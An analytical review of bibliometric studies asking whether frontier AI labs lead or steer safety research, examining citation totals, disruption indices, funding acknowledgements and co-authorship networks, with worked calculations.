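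These omissions all make the labs' totals too low, so correcting them would widen the labs' lead. I trust the basic finding that researchers cite the average lab paper much more than the average university paper, but not the exact totals or the order of the labs. There are also reasons to doubt that the lead means what it seems to.

In almost any field, a few papers receive most of the citations. If nine papers have 20 citations each and a tenth has 2,000, the mean is 218 and the median is 20. The study reports totals and means, which both depend heavily on papers like the tenth. This matters most for OpenAI and Anthropic, which have about 60 papers each after the adjustment. A median would show whether most of a lab's papers are widely cited or only a few. The regression is less sensitive to extreme values because it treats a paper with 13,000 citations the same as any other in the top 1%.

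Older papers have had more time to collect citations. A paper from January 2020 with 1,900 citations at the end of March 2025 has gained about one a day. A paper from January 2025 with 180 citations by then has gained about two a day, but its total is less than a tenth as large. Citation density, the number of citations per day since release, is a fairer way to compare the two, though papers don't gain citations at a steady rate.

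The study doesn't adjust for the age of papers, even in the regression. This probably helps Google DeepMind, which has a larger share of older papers because its output fell especially steeply between 2023 and 2024. It probably hurts Anthropic, which was founded in 2021. Comparing each paper only with others from the same year would remove most of the problem.

The number of citations a paper can collect is limited by how many people write on related subjects. The study's definition of alignment includes making AI systems "functional, helpful, and harmless", so it covers techniques that anyone building a chatbot might need. People who train a model to answer questions about tax law may cite InstructGPT without any interest in safety. If all 2,328 safety papers in the AI Safety Research Tracker had cited InstructGPT, they would account for only 18% of its 13,000 citations. Many safety papers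 appear outside the Tracker's three conferences, but most of the citations probably came from people working on something else.

A paper on a method for training chatbots will therefore be cited more than one on, say, biased medical advice, even if the second had more effect on the people who study its subject. This may explain part of the companies' lead, since they are strong in alignment. The regression compares papers within a category, but the alignment category contains both popular training methods and work that only safety specialists would read. Among safety benchmarks, where papers have more similar audiences, researchers have found that industry involvement did not predict citations.

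Google Scholar counts a lab's citations of its own papers, and the study doesn't remove them, although they don't show influence on outside research. A rough calculation suggests this is a smaller problem than the others. If Anthropic's staff had worked on 100 papers and each cited ten earlier Anthropic papers, that would be 1,000 citations, or about an eighth of the company's total. The share could be higher for a narrow subject that the lab's own staff dominate. Citations from one frontier lab to another also don't show influence on outside research.

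### Do the citations show that labs set the agenda?

*We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), the AI Disclosures Project's summary for general readers, has the heading "Corporate AI labs now set the agenda". A footnote limits this claim to applied work because the study doesn't distinguish applied from theoretical research. The full paper's conclusion makes a matching claim without that limit.

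Citations would show that labs steer outside safety research only if most came from safety researchers outside the labs, in papers that took up the lab's question rather than borrowing a method or mentioning the lab in a list of related work. Those researchers would also have to have chosen the question because of the lab's release, and the labs could not have been working on questions that outsiders had already made popular.

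The study counts how many papers cited each lab paper, but doesn't record who wrote the citing papers, what they were about or why they cited the lab's work. Its yearly breakdown by category covers the companies' work, so it can't show whether universities later moved towards the same subjects.

Some of their findings count against the claim. They report that ethics and bias research "now only receives attention from academic researchers". If the labs were setting the agenda for everyone, university researchers should have been losing interest in the subject too. They may have been, and there might be even more of this work without the labs, but universities at least did not follow companies in abandoning it.

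Strauss and colleagues also say that the companies influence how problems are framed, because companies increasingly treat bias as a matter of a model's personality and less as a measurable pattern of unfair errors. Their main examples are Anthropic's own publications on its models' values and welfare. These show that Anthropic frames bias this way, but showing influence would require examples of outsiders who had adopted the framing.

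The researchers trace the labs' interest in alignment partly to concern about existential risk (threats to humanity's survival), and they name Nick Bostrom at Oxford and Stuart Russell at UC Berkeley among the people who developed these ideas. They say this thinking spread through company research and eventually reached universities. But in this account the labs took up ideas that had started outside them, so part of the influence was from outside thinkers on the labs.

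They similarly concede that, for AI in general, their comparison doesn't account for originality and that universities often supply the ideas that companies refine. Their examples are transformers, neural networks and reinforcement learning. Transformers are an odd choice, since Google researchers introduced them in 2017, although that work built on earlier university research on attention, the core mechanism of transformers. The general point still matters for citation counts, because researchers tend to cite the most recent or best-known version of an idea. A lab that refines a university's method can therefore collect most of the citations for it.

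Strauss and colleagues found surprisingly little co-authorship between companies and universities, but they note that academic experts constantly take jobs at the labs and later return. When a professor joins a lab and continues the same project, her later papers count as lab papers, even though the university colleagues who keep citing her may not have changed their research direction.

The claim could still be true. The InstructGPT paper is a good candidate for having steered outside research. It has 13,000 citations, so it would be surprising if it had changed nobody's plans, and some of the people who cited it must have been outsiders looking for ways to make models safer. But the study leaves it out, and the researchers would need to look at the citing papers to find out how many of them it affected.

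They could start with the 795 university safety papers they already have and count how many cite the labs' safety papers in each year and category. If university papers on a subject rarely cited lab work before a release and often did afterwards, and the subject also grew faster than similar ones, that would be much better evidence of influence than a total. OpenAlex stores the references of many papers, so this is feasible for Google DeepMind. OpenAlex doesn't list Anthropic's papers under the company's name, so somebody would first have to identify them by hand.

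## Industry's weight in AI research as a whole

Company papers on safety get more citations than university papers, but the same might be true in other areas of AI. Studies of AI research in general give a baseline for the safety figures. Some measure companies' presence by counting their papers. Others compare resources, such as staff and computing power, or the attention company papers receive.

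### Company papers

At leading AI conferences, 22% of papers had at least one industry co-author in 2000, and 38% did in 2020. In *The De-democratization of AI* (2020), Ahmed and Wahed tried to estimate how much of the increase was caused by deep learning, the training of large neural networks. They collected 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences on AI and other subjects, such as software engineering. They took 2012 as the turning point because a neural network trained on graphics chips surprised the field that year by winning ImageNet, a contest in labelling photographs.

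Deep learning then spread quickly through AI but had much less effect on other parts of computer science. Ahmed and Wahed could therefore use conferences in those other areas to estimate, with a technique called generalised synthetic control, how many papers each group would have published at AI conferences if deep learning had not taken off. The table compares that estimate with what happened.

| Group | Difference in papers per year at each AI conference |
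| --- | --- |
| Large technology firms | +44 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 in the world | +40 |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −5 |

The firms' gain is large compared with their average of only 23 papers a year at a computer science conference. Some of the extra papers had only company authors, and others were collaborations with elite universities.

Ahmed and Wahed conclude that firms and elite universities crowded out other institutions, partly because those institutions lacked computing power. A lower-ranked university might have lost conference places to firms, or it might have lacked the chips to do competitive work, and the numbers would look the same either way. Theirs is one of the few studies in this literature with a counterfactual. Because that counterfactual is about deep learning, the study helps explain who gained when the methods changed,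 but it gives little evidence on whether university researchers changed subject because of what firms published.

Abdalla and colleagues studied the presence of large technology companies in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. They used 78,187 papers and the résumés of 701 authors, which can reveal past employers that a paper doesn't list. According to the summary in *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026), they found that the companies' presence had driven the field's development. Papers and résumés are good evidence of that presence, but they don't by themselves show that it drove the field's development.

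Companies write a much smaller share of AI papers overall than of papers at top conferences. Stanford HAI found that industry produced 11.5% of AI publications in 2024 and academia 68.1%, excluding papers with unknown affiliations. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) credits companies with 1,425 of 6,515 papers (about 22%) on foundation models, the large models that people adapt to many tasks. Google and Microsoft each published more of these papers than any university. These shares aren't strictly comparable, because the conference figure counts every paper with a company co-author, while Stanford HAI's sector shares add up to 100%. Even so, companies clearly have a larger share at the most selective venues.

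The AI Safety Research Tracker uses three of those venues, so its baseline should be closer to 38% than to 11.5%. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind together appear on at most a tenth of the tracker's safety papers, but that figure excludes other companies, such as Microsoft and Meta. A proper comparison would need the share of those papers with any industry co-author, which nobody seems to have published.

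### People, money and models

Companies have a larger lead in resources than in papers. The share of new AI PhDs from North American universities who went into industry rose from 21% in 2004 to almost 70% by 2020. The number of AI professors whom companies hired away from universities rose eightfold from 2006. In 2021, companies' models were on average 29 times as big as universities', which roughly indicates how much more computing power companies used.

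Companies made 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. On 20 well-known benchmarks, a company held the best score 62% of the time before 2017 and 91% of the time from 2020 on. The benchmark figures include models that companies built jointly with universities.

Spending comparisons are rougher. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* compares the $1.5 billion that the US government allocated to non-defence academic AI research in 2021 with a similar sum that Google spent on DeepMind alone. The DeepMind figure is from 2019 and covers the whole company, including salaries and projects that have little to do with published research.

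The most recent sector figures come from Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a list of notable AI models. Industry produced 90% of the notable models in 2024. Stanford HAI reports that in 2025 companies made 87 of the 95 notable models (91.6%). Universities made one without a company, companies and universities made five together, and other organisations made two. OpenAI made 19, Google 12 and Anthropic seven, so these three frontier labs made 40% of the 2025 models.

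Epoch's staff choose the models by hand. A model can qualify by advancing the state of the art, being historically significant or being highly cited, so the list partly reflects attention as well as resources. The totals also change as Epoch adds models. For 2025, the full chapter of the AI Index gives 50 notable American models, while its web page, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, gives 59. With a share above 90%, industry would still account for most of the models after corrections of that size, but small changes from year to year are not meaningful.

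The movement of new AI PhDs into industry may have reversed. According to Business Data Solutions' *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), a summary of the same index, the number of new AI PhDs in the US and Canada rose by 22% from 2022 to 2024, and the new PhDs took jobs in academia. It is unclear from the summary whether this means all of the graduates or only the increase. Either way, the figure of almost 70% for 2020 is too old to describe the present.

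Epoch's 2023 comparison of companies, *Who is leading in AI?*, covered citations, the size of training runs and contributions to the algorithms behind language models. It found that the companies that led on citations also stood out on the other two measures. It left out universities, so it can't show industry's weight relative to theirs.

### Citations and online attention

Färber and Tampakis wanted to measure the influence of company research by more than the number of papers. In *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (2023), they took a decade of AI papers from the Microsoft Academic Graph, a large database of publications, and used a register of research organisations to sort them into university, company and joint work. Their sample had about 72,000 papers by universities alone, 3,800 joint papers and 1,500 by companies alone.

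Papers with a company author received significantly more citations than papers without one. The test compared the papers' ranks by citation count, so a few famous papers could not have produced the result on their own. The result is therefore more robust than the averages that Strauss and colleagues report for generative AI.

Färber and Tampakis also found that company papers attracted considerably more attention online, based on scores from Altmetric, a firm that tracks mentions of research on the web. The score weights newspaper articles more than blog posts and blog posts more than tweets, and it counts each person only once per source. A company with a press office and a famous name could score well whatever its papers contained.

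Earlier studies differ on whether company papers are cited more than university papers, and Färber and Tampakis suggest that the pattern changed over time. Hartmann and Henkel studied 15,000 conference papers from 2004 to 2016 and found that company and university papers were of similar quality. Hagendorff and Meding found a higher median citation count for company papers at three machine-learning conferences from 2015 to 2019. Klinger and colleagues found the same in about 90,000 preprints, even after adjusting for the year, the subject and the number of institutions involved. Strauss and colleagues, by contrast, did not adjust for the year.

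Some of industry's advantage probably comes from hiring, since Jurowetzki and colleagues found that researchers whose work already had high average impact were more likely to leave universities for companies.

Funding shows a similar pattern to authorship. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* reports that 12% of industry-funded papers have high citation impact, against 4% of papers with other funding. Given this pattern across AI research, one would expect the labs to have an advantage in safety too. Evidence that they have a special influence on safety would require a larger advantage there than elsewhere, after adjusting for the age and subject of papers.

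Industry's share of the most cited papers, by contrast, appears to have fallen. Stanford HAI credits industry with 17 of the 100 most cited AI publications from 2021, 19 from 2022 and six from 2024. But these counts seem to leave out papers that companies wrote with universities, since Google alone is named on seven of the 2024 papers and Microsoft on five. The fall may therefore mean that companies now do more of their best-known work with universities, or that they publish less of it. Papers from 2024 have also had little time to gather citations, so that year's list could still change.

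### What companies publish on responsible AI

The study closest to safety is about responsible AI, which covers the ethical and social implications of AI. In *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research*, Ahmed, Das and colleagues (2024) measured how much of this research companies publish (its depth) and how many subjects it covers (its breadth). Nur Ahmed, who led the study, also co-wrote the 2020 conference study. The team revised the preprint in January 2026, but most of the data still end in 2022.

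They started with 1,771 companies that held at least one American AI patent and collected their peer-reviewed papers from Scopus, about 680,000 from 2010 to 2022. For comparison, they collected about 5.3 million papers from 100 leading American universities. They then trained two classifiers to find the papers on responsible AI, one using abstracts and the other using titles and the names of journals or conferences. The abstract classifier had 70% of the weight in the combined score. Most of the training examples of responsible AI came from three specialist conferences, FAccT, AIES and EAAMO.

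A hand check of 500 randomly chosen papers found that 92.4% were classified correctly. But responsible AI made up only about 0.2% of the papers, so a purely random 500 would have included about one of them, too few to show how well the method identifies them. A keyword search and a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, gave the same overall pattern, which is better evidence for the classification.

Of the 519 companies that had published any AI research, 34.5% had published something on responsible AI. Ahmed and colleagues compared the 100 companies with the most AI papers to 100 universities and found that responsible AI was a smaller part of the companies' output. However, IBM, Google and Microsoft had rates comparable to those of elite universities.

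To allow for quality, they also weighted each paper by its citations per year:

*w* = *c* / (current year − publication year + 1)

Here *c* is the paper's citation count. A 2018 paper with 50 citations would score 10 in 2022. The gap between companies and universities stayed about the same, but some companies moved up, perhaps because they publish only their best work.

At the three specialist conferences, the share of papers with an industry co-author stayed between about 20% and 23% from 2018 to 2022. At ten general AI conferences, it rose from 29% to 37%. These shares use full counting, so the researchers repeated the analysis with a form of fractional counting that also splits the share of an author with several employers. For a paper with *n* authors:

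industry weight = (1/*n*) × sum over authors of (company affiliations / all affiliations)

A paper with one author at Google, one with posts at both Google and Stanford, and two at Stanford has an industry weight of (1 + 0.5 + 0 + 0) / 4, or 0.375. By this measure too, industry's share roughly doubled in general AI and barely changed in responsible AI.

They also found that more than 250 companies had papers at each of the ten general conferences, compared with 33, 28 and six at the three specialist ones. This contrast means less, because the general conferences published 63,526 papers in those years and the specialist ones 851.

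Half of the 50 most cited papers from the three specialist conferences had an industry author, compared with about a fifth of all papers there. A few company researchers can evidently be prominent in a field that most companies ignore, and such a field may be a better model for safety research than AI research as a whole.

To compare the breadth of company and university research on responsible AI, Ahmed and colleagues analyzed 10,799 abstracts, 10,408 from papers by university authors only and 391 from papers by company authors only. They used k-means clustering to group abstracts with similar word frequencies, fitted topic models, and counted terms chosen in advance, such as "carbon footprint" and "human dignity". Company papers concentrated on explainable AI, algorithmic fairness and other technical subjects, while university papers gave more space to ethics, human rights and social effects.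 Both groups worked on privacy. The pattern held when the researchers varied the number of clusters, and when they used a random sample of 400 university papers to roughly match the number of company papers.

Their account of change over time is weaker. In the main text they write that companies' subjects became more concentrated, but in the appendix they report that companies went from four subjects in 2018 to seven in 2022, while universities went from eight to ten. The appendix figures come from the three specialist conferences. Of those 851 papers, 802 had a university author, which leaves at most 49 written by companies alone in five years, or about ten a year. That is too few to cover ten subjects well, whatever the companies' interests.

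In the same sample of 49 papers, companies typically took up a subject only after universities had introduced it. If that pattern held for safety, it would count against the idea that labs set the agenda, but the sample is too small to establish it even for responsible AI.

Ahmed and colleagues also examined whether companies use responsible-AI research by counting the papers that American patents cite. Patents cited 396 university papers on responsible AI and 15,236 on conventional AI, which the researchers treat as a sign of limited use. But that ratio, 2.6%, is close to the 2.5% they use as a reference for the amount of responsible-AI research relative to conventional AI research. If universities publish at about that ratio, patents cite their responsible-AI papers about as often as one would expect. The ratio for company papers is lower, at 1.2% (88 against 7,532). The researchers acknowledge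 that patents are a slow and partial record, and much responsible-AI research is not something anyone would patent.

The frontier labs hardly feature in these figures. The 100 leading companies include Google and DeepMind but not OpenAI or Anthropic. They also include Ford, Pfizer and the oil-services company Halliburton. Ahmed and colleagues mention Anthropic's work on training models with written principles as an example of substantial company research, but their figures don't cover it.

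### Control or a division of labour

Some people read the general figures as a sign that companies are gaining control over AI research. Ahmed and Wahed argue that conferences shape the direction of computer science and that AI firms often prefer commercial research, so a field with more firms and fewer universities may develop in a worse direction. In many sciences, universities could leave applied work to companies and keep control of basic research. That is harder in AI, because the same models are often used for both. The transformer, for example, was a basic advance that companies put into products almost immediately.

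Others see a division of labour in which companies pay for expensive knowledge that everyone can use. Academic researchers widely use free software from companies, such as Meta's PyTorch and Google's TensorFlow, to train neural networks, and companies have released models that few universities could have afforded to train. Hartmann and Henkel think companies do basic AI research mainly because they own the data it needs, which gives them a comparative advantage. On this view, it makes sense for universities to collaborate with companies or work on something cheaper.

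Both sides can accept nearly all of the numbers above. Companies account for 91.6% of notable models, which shows both that they could set the direction of research and that they are paying for it. Companies' focus on explainability and universities' focus on ethics could be a sensible split, or could mean that universities have no say over the systems companies build.

Stanford HAI found that 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 came out without their training code, and only four with open-source code. In 2020 the two groups were about equal. The most common form of release was access through an API, which lets outsiders send questions to a model without having a copy of it. The second most common was publishing the weights with no restrictions. Companies still provide a good deal that outsiders can use, but the argument that they pay for public knowledge is weaker than it was in 2020.

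The argument for control is harder to test because it depends on what university researchers would otherwise have studied. The order in which subjects appear gives a hint. Hagendorff and Meding found that university papers used fashionable machine-learning terms such as "adversarial" about two years later than company papers, but they found no significant difference for terms about social impact. Universities may have been following companies, or companies may have had the computers to reach the same subjects first.

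The general results may not apply to safety research. Computing power is central to Ahmed and Wahed's explanation of companies' growing presence, but its importance varies between safety projects. A group can study the inside of a small open model on modest hardware, whereas research on the dangers of the most capable systems may need access that only a lab can grant. Labs may therefore have a great deal of power over some safety questions and little over others, which a single figure for the whole field would hide.

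Companies may also have different motives in safety research. Better translation or image recognition gives a company something to sell, so it has reason to publish tools that attract other researchers to the subject. It has less reason to study the harm its own products cause. Counts of company papers and citations won't capture any influence companies have by neglecting such subjects or withholding the access outsiders need to study them.

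Charities also matter more in safety, as the acknowledgments in the Tracker's papers suggest, and the general studies mostly compare only companies with universities.

The general studies are also old by the standards of safety research. The responsible-AI study's data on company and university papers end in 2022, and about 95% of the Tracker's safety papers appeared after that year.

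## Who cites whom and who writes with whom

Strauss and colleagues' totals show how often researchers cite lab papers, but not who cites them or why. Some studies track who cites or writes with whom by treating research as a network, in which papers or people are points linked by citations or shared bylines. Others use the words around each citation to infer its purpose.

### What a citation does in a text

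*Identifying Meaningful Citations* (Valenzuela, Ha and Etzioni, 2015) sorts citations by whether the citing paper mentions the earlier paper as related work, compares results with it, uses it or extends it. It calls the first two types incidental and the last two important. An expert labelled 465 citations between computational linguistics papers and judged 14.6% of them important. If that share held for the 13,000 citations of InstructGPT, about 1,900 papers would have used or extended it. The real share is probably higher, because InstructGPT describes a method that many people copied.

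Valenzuela and colleagues then trained a program to find the important citations. The best clues were how often the citing paper mentioned the work and in which sections, since a mention under "Methods" usually means that the researchers used it. When the program was set to catch 90% of the important citations, 65% of the citations it flagged were important. Suppose outsiders cite the labs' safety papers 10,000 times and 1,500 of those citations are important. The program would find 1,350 of them but flag about 2,080 citations, so counting the flagged citations would overstate the number of important ones by nearly 40%.

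The program also treats a shared author as a sign of importance, because people often extend their own work. That makes sense in general, but it favours citations between colleagues over citations by strangers, so a study of lab influence would have to remove papers that share an author with the lab paper before using the results.

*An Analysis of the Impact of Gold Open Access Publications* (2024) reports that Semantic Scholar's "highly influential" label is based on this method, and that somewhat fewer than 15% of citations in its computer science sample had the label. The label is meant to pick out work that the citing researchers used or extended. This makes it a better sign of influence than a bare citation, but it can't identify steering.

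Zhu and colleagues came closer to measuring influence in *Measuring academic influence* (2015). They defined an influential reference as one that inspired a new idea, method, experiment or research problem at the core of the citing paper, and they asked researchers to pick out such references in their own papers. *What Do Citation Counts Measure?* (2019), a review of citation research, gives the share of influential references as 10.3%. Zhu and colleagues' program did poorly on papers it had not seen, with an F1 score of 37% according to *A Decade of In-text Citation Analysis* (2020). F1 is high only when a program finds most of its targets and rarely flags anything else. Valenzuela and colleagues' program had an F1 score of about 75%. The two teams used different data, but it is plausible that a program can detect use more easily than inspiration.

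Even the 75% may be optimistic. Pride and Knoth tested a similar program on the same 465 citations in *Incidental or influential?* (2017). The program found many of the important citations easily, but its precision fell substantially when it had to find 90% of them.

Language models are the newer option. Koloveas, Chatzopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Predict Citation Intent?*, gave twelve open models short passages and asked what each citation was for. The best model reached an F1 of about 78% when choosing between background, method and comparison of results. The best score on a second dataset, with six classes, was about 65%. The second dataset is more relevant to steering because it has a class for motivation, but it is small. *Leveraging GANs for citation intent classification* (2025) reports that it has 139 test citations across all six classes and an average passage length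 of 33 words.

A better classifier would still depend on what the researchers chose to write. The doctoral student in Utrecht, who changed her thesis because of a lab's paper, might cite that paper only in a list of related work. The postdoctoral researcher in Lisbon had already started his study, but he might write that the lab's findings motivated it because that makes a stronger opening. Even a perfect classifier would then count him, and not her, as influenced by the lab.

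### Company money in the acknowledgements

Other researchers have studied citations in bulk, without reading the text around them. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and colleagues examined 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences, concentrating on 2018 to 2022. They sorted the papers into three groups by the funding they acknowledge: industry, public bodies or nonprofits, and none recorded. This identifies university work that a company paid for, which a count of affiliations misses. However, company staff don't usually acknowledge their employer as a funder, so many papers written inside the labs probably ended up in the third group.

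To test whether researchers favour industry-funded work, Gnewuch and colleagues devised the Citation Preference Ratio:

CPR(*f*) = *C*(*f*) / (*C* × *N*(*f*) / *N*)

*C*(*f*) is the number of citations to papers with funding type *f*, and *C* is the total number of citations. *N*(*f*) is the number of papers with funding type *f*, and *N* is the total number of papers. Suppose 10% of papers are industry-funded, and they receive 150 of 1,000 citations. We would expect them to receive 100, so the ratio of actual to expected citations is 1.5. A ratio of 1 means no preference.

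The ratio for industry-funded papers rose from 2019 and was above 1 by 2021. Papers without recorded funding had a higher ratio until 2022, although it was falling. Their higher ratio could partly reflect citations of the labs' own papers, so it isn't clear evidence against company influence. The ratio for industry-funded papers includes citations from other industry-funded papers, which any measure of influence on everyone else would have to exclude.

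The study's high-citation rates, such as 12% for industry-funded papers, are based on the h5-index. This is the largest number *h* such that *h* papers from the past five years have at least *h* citations each.

| Funding | Papers | h5-index | h5-index as share of papers | Median citations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Industry | 4,801 | 570 | 12% | 86 |
| Public or nonprofit | 25,190 | 893 | 4% | 44 |
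| None recorded | 19,820 | 380 | 2% | 10 |

An industry-funded paper counted as highly cited if it had 570 citations, while the threshold for a publicly funded paper was 893. The method also favours small groups. If every paper had 50 citations, a group of 100 papers would have an h5-index of 50, so 50% of its papers would count as highly cited. A group of 1,000 would have the same index but a rate of only 5%. The medians are better evidence, and the median was still about twice as high for industry-funded papers as for papers with other funding.

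However, funding explains little of the variation in citations between individual papers. Gnewuch and colleagues found a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations. Funding therefore accounts for less than 2% of the variance (the square of the correlation), not 13.3% as they concluded.

They also measured insularity, the tendency of a group's papers to cite members of the same group. They took the share of industry-funded papers' citations that went to other industry-funded papers and subtracted the average share across all three groups:

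insularity = (industry-funded papers' share of citations to industry-funded work) − (average share across the three groups)

The result was about 2 percentage points, so industry-funded papers cited each other slightly more than average. The paper's full title refers to "Greater Insularity", but by this measure industry-funded research was the least insular of the three groups. Its citations were also slightly more recent than those of unfunded papers, by about three months on average.

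The data end in 2022, before most of the growth in safety research. They also leave out NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, because the researchers could not match it in Scopus.

### Attention and disruption

The disruption index is an attempt to measure whether a paper changed the direction of later work. It is high when later papers cite the work without citing that work's own references:

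disruption index = (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b* + *c*)

Here *a* is the number of later papers that cite the work but none of its references, *b* is the number that cite the work and at least one of its references, and *c* is the number that cite at least one of the references but not the work. The index runs from −1 to 1.

Suppose a lab publishes a paper on jailbreaks that cites ten earlier papers. Over five years, 60 papers cite the lab's paper but none of the ten, 20 cite it along with some of the ten, and 120 cite some of the ten but not the lab's paper. The index is (60 − 20) / 200, or 0.2. For a second lab paper, the same counts might be 300, 300 and 400. It has 600 citations, compared with 80 for the first, but its index is 0 because half of the papers that cite it also cite the earlier work it drew on.

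In *Visibility Is Not Disruption*, Chow and Poon, two students at the University of Hong Kong, compared this index with plain citation counts for 399,881 AI papers published from 2010 to 2021. They ranked papers within each year and estimated a paper's chance of reaching the top 10% on each measure.

| Papers by | Top 10% for citations | Top 10% for disruption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Universities only | 9.4% | 10.3% |
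| Universities and companies together | 15.4% | 7.8% |
| Companies only | 19.3% | 7.8% |

Chow and Poon found that company papers were about twice as likely as university papers to be among the most cited, but about a quarter less likely to be among the most disruptive. They conclude that attracting attention isn't the same as redirecting research, a difference that citation totals for safety papers don't capture. But the disruption gap is only 2.5 percentage points, and they describe their results as associations, not causes. Only papers from part of 2021 had a full five years of citations, and OpenAlex, their source, contains only published and indexed work.

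The index can also make obscure papers look highly disruptive, because a paper with one citation can get the maximum score if nobody cites its references. Chow and Poon mention no minimum number of citations in their summary. If they didn't set one, part of the universities' lead could come from papers with very few citations.

A high score on the index can also reflect a change in which paper gets credit rather than in what researchers study. If a lab refines a university's method and later researchers cite only the lab's version, the lab's paper will score highly even though people are still working on the same problem. Conversely, a lab paper that opened up a new question would score low if the researchers who pursued it also cited the earlier work the paper built on.

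The evidence on whether companies' papers are more disruptive is mixed. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* summarises a 2024 study of hundreds of thousands of conference papers by Liang and colleagues, which found that papers by industrial teams were more likely to be disruptive as well as highly cited. The Hong Kong data include journal articles and preprints, so the two studies may describe different parts of AI research. Neither covers safety research separately.

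### Who writes with whom in safety

The network studies of safety research use co-authorship. Social science doctoral students at Columbia University decided against counting citations and instead mapped the co-authors of 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025. The papers had 1,815 authors at 363 institutions.

The students linked two institutions whenever their staff had written a paper together. They made the link stronger when more people on each side were involved:

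strength = ln(1 + authors from A × authors from B)

If a paper has five authors from each of two institutions, the link between the institutions is ln(26), or about 3.3. If nine authors come from one institution and one from the other, the link is ln(10), or about 2.3.

They then measured each institution's position in the network with eigenvector centrality, which gives an institution a high score if it has strong links to other high-scoring institutions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had written the most papers, but they ranked much lower on centrality, where elite universities were at the top.

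The labs' low centrality in the co-authorship network probably reflects how they write papers more than how many people read them. A paper with forty authors, all from Anthropic, adds to Anthropic's output but creates no links between institutions, while a paper by three people at three universities creates three. The labs could have the lowest centrality in the network and still have written the papers that everyone else was responding to.

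The students also calculated assortativity, which measures whether institutions tend to work with others of the same type. A score of 1 means they work only with their own type, and 0 means type makes no difference. The score was 0.087. Companies, universities and nonprofits therefore worked together about as often as expected by chance, counting only work between different institutions.

A few people connect much of the network. For individuals, the students used betweenness centrality, which counts how often someone is on the shortest path between two other people. Fewer than 10% of authors had more than one affiliation across the papers, but they made up over 60% of the top quarter by betweenness. Most of them had changed jobs in mid-career. People who move between labs and universities can bring research questions with them, which citation counts don't measure. *Pathways to AGI* (2026),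 a study of who has worked where in frontier AI, notes that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI after two to four years. It still calls the network of companies and researchers "deeply insular", since the same people move between a small number of organisations.

The weakest part of the Columbia study is its choice of papers. The students wanted to capture the field's canon, so they started from landmark papers, added others from social media, forums and Google Scholar, and checked the result against reading lists. A list of famous papers is likely to favour the labs, so the finding that the labs produced the most papers may not hold for safety research as a whole. In the AI Safety Research Tracker, even Google DeepMind's staff appear on fewer than 5% of the safety papers.

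Readers of the study objected that 200 papers were too few. One suggested adding everything from the fellowship programmes, which would bring the total to perhaps 400 or 500, and said the universities might appear central partly because of how fellows and mentors list their affiliations. Another noted that about 5,000 papers cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which is in the corpus. The students agreed that a larger corpus would be an important check but worried that choosing papers by keyword would distort the results. Their results describe the people behind the field's best-known papers, and the rest of the field may be organised differently.

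### Safety and ethics researchers

Roytburg and Miller used a much larger corpus in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences, dated 2020 to 2025, and kept those that contained at least one of 114 safety terms or 102 ethics terms. In a test on papers they had labelled by hand, this filter wrongly passed 41% of the unrelated papers as safety and 56% as ethics, so they had a language model check each remaining paper. This check left 6,442 papers, and the model agreed with human reviewers more than 90% of the time.

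One study classed authors as safety, ethics or mixed according to the terms in their papers, and built a network of the 4,564 people who had written at least two of the papers. Its main result is that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. The share was 73.5% for collaborations involving a safety researcher and 68.2% for those involving an ethics researcher.

The overall figure can be higher than both of the others if the study leaves out every collaboration that involves a mixed author. In that case, for every 100 links between safety and ethics researchers, 73.5% corresponds to about 277 links within safety, and 68.2% to about 214 within ethics. Then 491 of 591 links stay within a group, which is 83.1%. The same calculation reproduces the study's overall figure for its network of papers.

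But 51% of the people in the network are mixed authors, so the 83.1% seems to describe only collaborations between specialists. Specialists do mostly work with others on their own side, but the figure doesn't show that four in five of all collaborations in the field stay on one side of the divide.

Roytburg and Miller also report that the links between the two groups depend on very few people. The best-connected 5% of authors were on 88.1% of the shortest paths between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. When they shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. Most of this concentration arises because a few people write a great many papers, as in many fields.

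The distances give better evidence of a divide, though a modest one. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other, compared with 21.5% under random labels. Roytburg and Miller found that 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers were this close, but only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers, slightly less than for safety–ethics pairs. By seven steps, the difference between pairs within a group and pairs across groups was no longer statistically significant.

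The study doesn't compare labs with outsiders, but Roytburg and Miller have published their code and filtered data, so someone could replace the safety and ethics labels with "lab" and "outside" and run the same tests. That would show how rarely the labs write with outsiders, in a corpus thirty times the size of the Columbia one. It wouldn't show who reads the labs' work. Roytburg and Miller chose co-authorship because citations are a noisy sign of how people received an idea, and they say their results measure social separation, not a complete lack of shared ideas.

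### Insular labs and their outside readers

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes an ethnography of the safety community by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, who found a close-knit group with its own jargon, a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and an outsized influence on policy. The labs could likewise be insular, mostly citing and writing with their own researchers, and still have a lot of influence within safety research if outsiders use what they publish.

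To measure both, researchers would need to count citations in each direction. Suppose a corpus has 2,000 safety papers, 100 of them from labs, and the citations between them look like this:

| Citing papers | Citations to lab papers | Citations to outside papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lab | 300 | 700 |
| Outside | 900 | 8,100 |

The labs are insular. They wrote 5% of the papers, but 30% of their citations go to lab work, six times the share expected by chance. Outsiders also favor lab work, which gets 10% of their citations, twice the expected share. A quarter of the 1,200 citations to lab work come from the labs themselves, so the total alone would hide the difference between the two groups.

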